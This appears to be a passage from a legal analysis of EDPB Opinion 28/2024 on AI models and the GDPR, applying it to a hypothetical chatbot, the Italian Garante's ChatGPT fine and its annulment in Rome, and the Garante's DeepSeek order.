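In the third scenario, the repair company notices the problem before anyone uses the chatbot. It produces a version that passes the anonymity test and either runs it or sells it. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of such a model, so the unlawful training should not affect it. The authority still has to examine the evidence of anonymity, as it would for any other model, rather than accept a mere assertion.

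The GDPR still applies to new personal data. When a customer types in their address to find a plumber, the company needs a legal basis for using it. But the lawfulness of that use does not depend on how the company handled the forum data.

One can object that this rewards unlawful collection. The company took fifteen years of posts without a legal basis, removed the traces, and now owns a product it could not have lawfully built in the same way. A competitor that asked forum members for permission would have spent more and perhaps collected less.

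The EDPB says authorities keep all their powers over the original processing. They can fine the company for the scraping and the training, and order it to erase the dataset. They can also examine the anonymisation, which is itself processing of personal data. Under Article 83 GDPR, the fine can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reply is right about the law, but some incentive to collect data unlawfully remains. Doing so can still be profitable if the model is worth more than the fine, or if the company doubts that anyone will find out. The opinion is also unclear on whether an authority could order the anonymous model erased. It refers to the power to order erasure, but such an order would be hard to defend as proportionate when the model contains no personal data. In practice, the anonymity test may be the greater obstacle for the company,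 especially with a large language model trained on the open web. The third scenario seems more realistic for smaller models trained for a narrow task, such as predicting when a boiler will fail.

Article 2-decies of Italy's Data Protection Code, which the EDPB mentions in a footnote, bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. In the first two scenarios, this gives the Garante a further argument against running the model. In the third, the finished model contains no data to which the ban could apply, though someone could argue that turning unlawfully collected posts into an anonymous model already violates the ban.

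### Scorza on erasure

Scorza has made no known statement on when a model counts as anonymous, or on whether an authority should delete one. He discussed erasure in a June 2024 article for the Italian website Agenda Digitale. Marzocchi (2024), in *Re*, reproduces a mailing-list exchange that contains a passage from the article. Scorza wrote that people who do not object before the collection begins seem forced to settle for having the company keep their data out of the service's output. Even then, the company excludes only the data they have specifically pointed out, and they cannot hope that it will really stop processing everything it holds on them. He thought it was already too late to object to most of the companies concerned, and attributed these limits to the state of the technology.

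Giacomo Tesio, a participant in the exchange, disagreed sharply. He replied that nothing technical prevents a developer from rebuilding its model from a dataset that excludes the data of people who object, and that developers replace their models all the time for commercial reasons. He saw cost as the only obstacle, and added that the freedom to do business is not a right to profit.

Tesio is right that retraining is possible, and the opinion later named it as a remedy that authorities may consider. But the opinion also lets them consider whether a remedy is financially feasible, so cost has some legal relevance. One person's request is unlikely to justify retraining a large model, but an unlawful dataset covering millions of people might. Scorza's description fits the case of a single request better than that of an unlawful dataset.

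The Garante had already made a similar allowance for technical limits in its first orders to OpenAI. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required a tool that let people have wrong personal data in ChatGPT's output corrected or, where the technology of the time made that impossible, have their data erased. Scorza took part in the meeting, but Stanzione presented the case and the board made the decision. The order did not specify whether the data had to be erased from the model's weights.

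Legal scholars are still working on that question. Orofino, in *Il diritto all'oblio alla prova dell'intelligenza artificiale*, asks whether the right to be forgotten is developing into a right to have a model "de-trained", and whether erasure applies only from the request onwards or also retroactively. If erasure applied only from the request onwards, a developer could argue that it only has to exclude the data from its next model and block them in the current model's output. Retroactive erasure would make it much harder to leave the existing weights unchanged.

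## What the opinion means for the ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases

The Garante did not cite the opinion in either of its two best-known AI cases. Its ChatGPT decision is dated six weeks before the EDPB adopted the opinion, and its DeepSeek order of January 2025 does not mention it. Both cases raise questions that the opinion answers, but neither the Garante nor Scorza is known to have applied it to them, so any account of how it applies is an inference.

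### The fine against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president urgently restricted OpenAI's use of data from people in Italy, ten days after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. On 11 April the Garante's board suspended the restriction, subject to nine conditions, including a tool for objecting to training, an age check and a public information campaign.

The investigation continued and led to decision 755, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Vice-president Cerrina Feroni presented the case to the board, on which Scorza sat. The Garante found five breaches and fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.58% of its worldwide turnover in 2023.

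| What the Garante found | When it considered the breach complete | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | 320,000 euros |
| OpenAI could not show that it had a legal basis for training before it began, did not inform people properly and did not check users' ages | 30 November 2022 | 9 million euros for all three |
| OpenAI did not run the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | 5.68 million euros |

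More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's handling of the campaign. The Garante had told OpenAI to agree the content with it and to use radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI instead arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in *la Repubblica*, bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*, and put up a page on its website, all without consulting the Garante first. In decision 755 the Garante therefore ordered a new six-month campaign. According to Garante Privacy, this was the first use of a power in Article 166(7) of Italy's Data Protection Code. OpenAI never had to run the new campaign, because its appeal automatically suspended the order.

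OpenAI's main defence was that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected a mass audience. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered the service. The Garante replied that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT worldwide from its launch on 30 November 2022. OpenAI also pointed to more than 170 posts and papers about its work. The Garante thought it very unlikely that an average user would read research papers to find out what a company was doing with their data.

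### A decision dated before the opinion

The Garante's decision is dated 2 November 2024, before the EDPB adopted its opinion on 17 December. But in its announcement of 20 December, the Garante said it had adopted the decision "in recent days" and after the EDPB had published its opinion.

The text of the decision supports the earlier date. In it, the Garante cites several EDPB documents, including the ChatGPT taskforce's report of May 2024, but not Opinion 28/2024. Chiara (2025), in a law journal report that discusses the decision in light of the opinion, dates the decision to 2 November and its publication by the Garante to 20 December. The announcement therefore seems right about the publication but wrong, or at least loosely worded, about the adoption.

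The Garante has a seat on the EDPB and may well have known in November what the opinion was likely to contain. It may also have held back the decision until the opinion came out. Both are guesses, and neither would make the opinion part of the decision's reasoning.

### The narrow finding on training

The announcement said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Garante did not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for the training.

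The Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any legal basis by the day ChatGPT launched. OpenAI said that it and its lawyers began the written assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The copy it gave the Garante that November was undated. OpenAI had collected its web data and trained the earlier GPT-3 model before the launch, but the Garante used the launch date because the GDPR applied to OpenAI only from then on.

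The Garante expressly left open whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis. Four days before the date of the decision, Bertuzzi reported Scorza's view that legitimate interest was the least imperfect basis available. The decision is compatible with that view but doesn't show that Scorza argued for it on the board.

Under the opinion, the narrow finding would probably stand, since a developer must carry out and document the three-step test before it starts. The question the Garante left open is harder, and its file contains facts on both sides. OpenAI said it had excluded websites with large amounts of personal data and used nothing that required a login. But more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI also confirmed that at first, people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out. The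 Garante considered that these people might include the entire Italian population and had practically no expectation of such use. On these facts, OpenAI would probably fail the balancing test for the months after the launch.

At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI also argued that its model consists of strings of numbers and code, not a database, and that personal data must count as "dematerialised" once software has split the text into tokens for training. The Garante did not rule on this argument about anonymity. The opinion rejects the general form of the argument, so OpenAI's model would still have to pass the anonymity test.

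One of OpenAI's safeguards might count against it. According to the Garante's record of the hearing, the company described a "deduplication" process in which the model learns only from information that appears several times on the web, so that it picks up less about ordinary people. Deduplication normally means removing repeated copies. If the record is correct, OpenAI's process instead kept repeated text, which a model is most likely to memorise.

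At the same hearing, OpenAI explained that it handles erasure requests by keeping the data out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training of future models. This resembles the limited remedy Scorza described in his article two months later, and he may have had the case in mind. The Garante did not order OpenAI to erase or retrain any model.

### Completed and continuing breaches

OpenAI incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. Ireland's data protection authority recognised the company as OpenAI's EU establishment from 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings on 26 January, but the one-stop shop rule now gave the Irish authority the lead on OpenAI's cross-border processing.

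The Garante responded by dividing the case into continuing infringements, which lasted over time or consisted of repeated acts, and completed ones, which were already over. For example, a company that fails to report a data breach within the required 72 hours completes the infringement when the deadline passes. The Garante argued that it could still punish completed infringements because no lead authority had existed when OpenAI committed them.

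It sent the two continuing matters to Ireland: the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells users about people, which OpenAI was still working on, and whether legitimate interest could justify the training and the running of the service after the launch. The Irish authority, which had asked the EDPB for the opinion, therefore received the most important question about training.

The division was less clear than the Garante made it sound. The Garante classified the poor privacy information as a breach completed on launch day, but when it assessed how serious the breaches were, it described them as lasting from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023.

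Ireland is not known to have issued a decision on either matter. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that by March 2026 no European authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

### The Rome judgment

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first, that the Garante was no longer competent, and annulled the entire decision. It did not rule on the other nine, which included the legal basis for training, the privacy information and the size of the fine.

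The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company sets up in the EU while a case is pending. The court therefore relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, under which the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante had opened its case lawfully but had not decided it by 15 February 2024, so it should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

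The Garante had read the 2019 opinion as covering only continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the issue "mainly" concerned those. The judge, Damiana Colla, answered that "mainly" does not exclude other breaches. She read the EDPB as only observing that a company is more likely to move during a long breach. She also objected that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the breaches before deciding who could rule on them. She noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

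Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court took the case away from the Garante without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland cannot, no authority can punish it. The data breach is the clearest example, because the deadline for reporting it expired on 23 March 2023, a day before the Irish company existed. OpenAI met the deadline, but it reported the breach to Ireland, which had no special role at the time.

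The court is more convincing on the word "mainly" than on the consequences. It seems to have assumed that Ireland would carry on with the whole case, as the 2019 opinion describes. Christakis and Monga consider the law unsettled and suggest that the Court of Justice may have to decide. Until the law is settled, a company from outside the EU has a reason to open an office in a member state of its choice before any authority finishes a case against it.

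The court did not mention Opinion 28/2024, but it based its decision on the 2019 opinion, which the EDPB adopted under the same article of the GDPR. The court accepted that such an opinion is not a primary source of EU law, but treated it as authoritative guidance for judges as well as authorities. An Italian court would probably give Opinion 28/2024 similar weight.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, but there is no known report that it has. The Garante has removed the decision from its website, "temporarily" according to its notice. Scorza left the board two months before the judgment and has made no known public comment on it.

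### The DeepSeek order

The Garante moved much faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot which personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. The Garante's press release, *IA* (2025), says it also asked what information they used for training. If they scraped the web, they had to explain how they informed users and non-users. They had 20 days to answer.

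They answered the next day. According to the Garante's order, they said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante therefore concluded that the companies were offering the service to people in Italy. Its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls their answer entirely insufficient.

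The same day, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service. It found that they had failed to cooperate, had published a privacy policy only in English, had not stated a legal basis for each use of data, and had no representative in the EU. It also found that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's security rules. The order calls the restriction "definitive", even though the Garante imposed it urgently and before completing its investigation. It also dates the privacy policy 5 December 2025, ten months after the order.

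Scorza's remark in the summer of 2024 about acting fast on AI, even at the risk of mistakes, would also fit this order. But he made it before the DeepSeek case, so we can only infer that he would defend the order in the same terms. Cerrina Feroni again presented the case to the board.

### Enforcing the order from Rome

A company that ignores the order risks criminal penalties under Italian law and a fine under the GDPR. Italy would probably struggle to enforce either against companies based in China. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that DeepSeek named an EU representative only in late May 2025, about four months after the order.

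App stores are easier to reach, and authorities can notify them of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But the Cross-Border Data Forum points out that a notice does not compel a store to remove an app, and that authorities would need a binding order under a different article. Removing the app also would not block the website.

The order still had some effect. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the ban was continuing and that DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is probably true for the app and for businesses that want to comply with the law, though a determined user may find a way to use the chatbot.

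DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so under the GDPR the one-stop shop does not apply to it, even if it names a representative. Each national authority can act on its own territory, and according to Christakis and Monga about a dozen are investigating in parallel. They have no lead authority, so Opinion 28/2024 is one of the few things that could keep them from reaching different views on DeepSeek's training. If DeepSeek opened an EU office that an authority recognised, the Rome court's reasoning would require all the investigating authorities to hand over any case they had not yet decided.

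The Garante has made no finding on the training itself. Under the opinion, it could also have considered a breach of the accountability rule, because DeepSeek's reply gave very little evidence that the model was anonymous.

### Companies that run DeepSeek's models themselves

DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download and run. The order covers only processing within the DeepSeek service. A company in Italy can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data, so the order does not appear to cover that use.

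The opinion covers it if the model contains personal data. Like the hardware chain in the repair chatbot example, the company would have to check for itself whether DeepSeek had trained the model lawfully. It could not expect much documentation from DeepSeek, which had declined to give the Garante a proper answer.

It could correctly point out that the Garante declared the chatbot service unlawful, not the training. An authority could reply that the Garante's unanswered questions about training were public and that a careful company would have noticed them.

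The company has one advantage over a ChatGPT customer because it holds the weights and can test them. It could try to extract names and phone numbers from the model, record the results, and limit how it uses the model. A firm that uses the model internally to sort invoices would have a fairly good case. A firm that offers the public a tool for looking up people would need to know much more about the training data, and DeepSeek may be the only source of that information.
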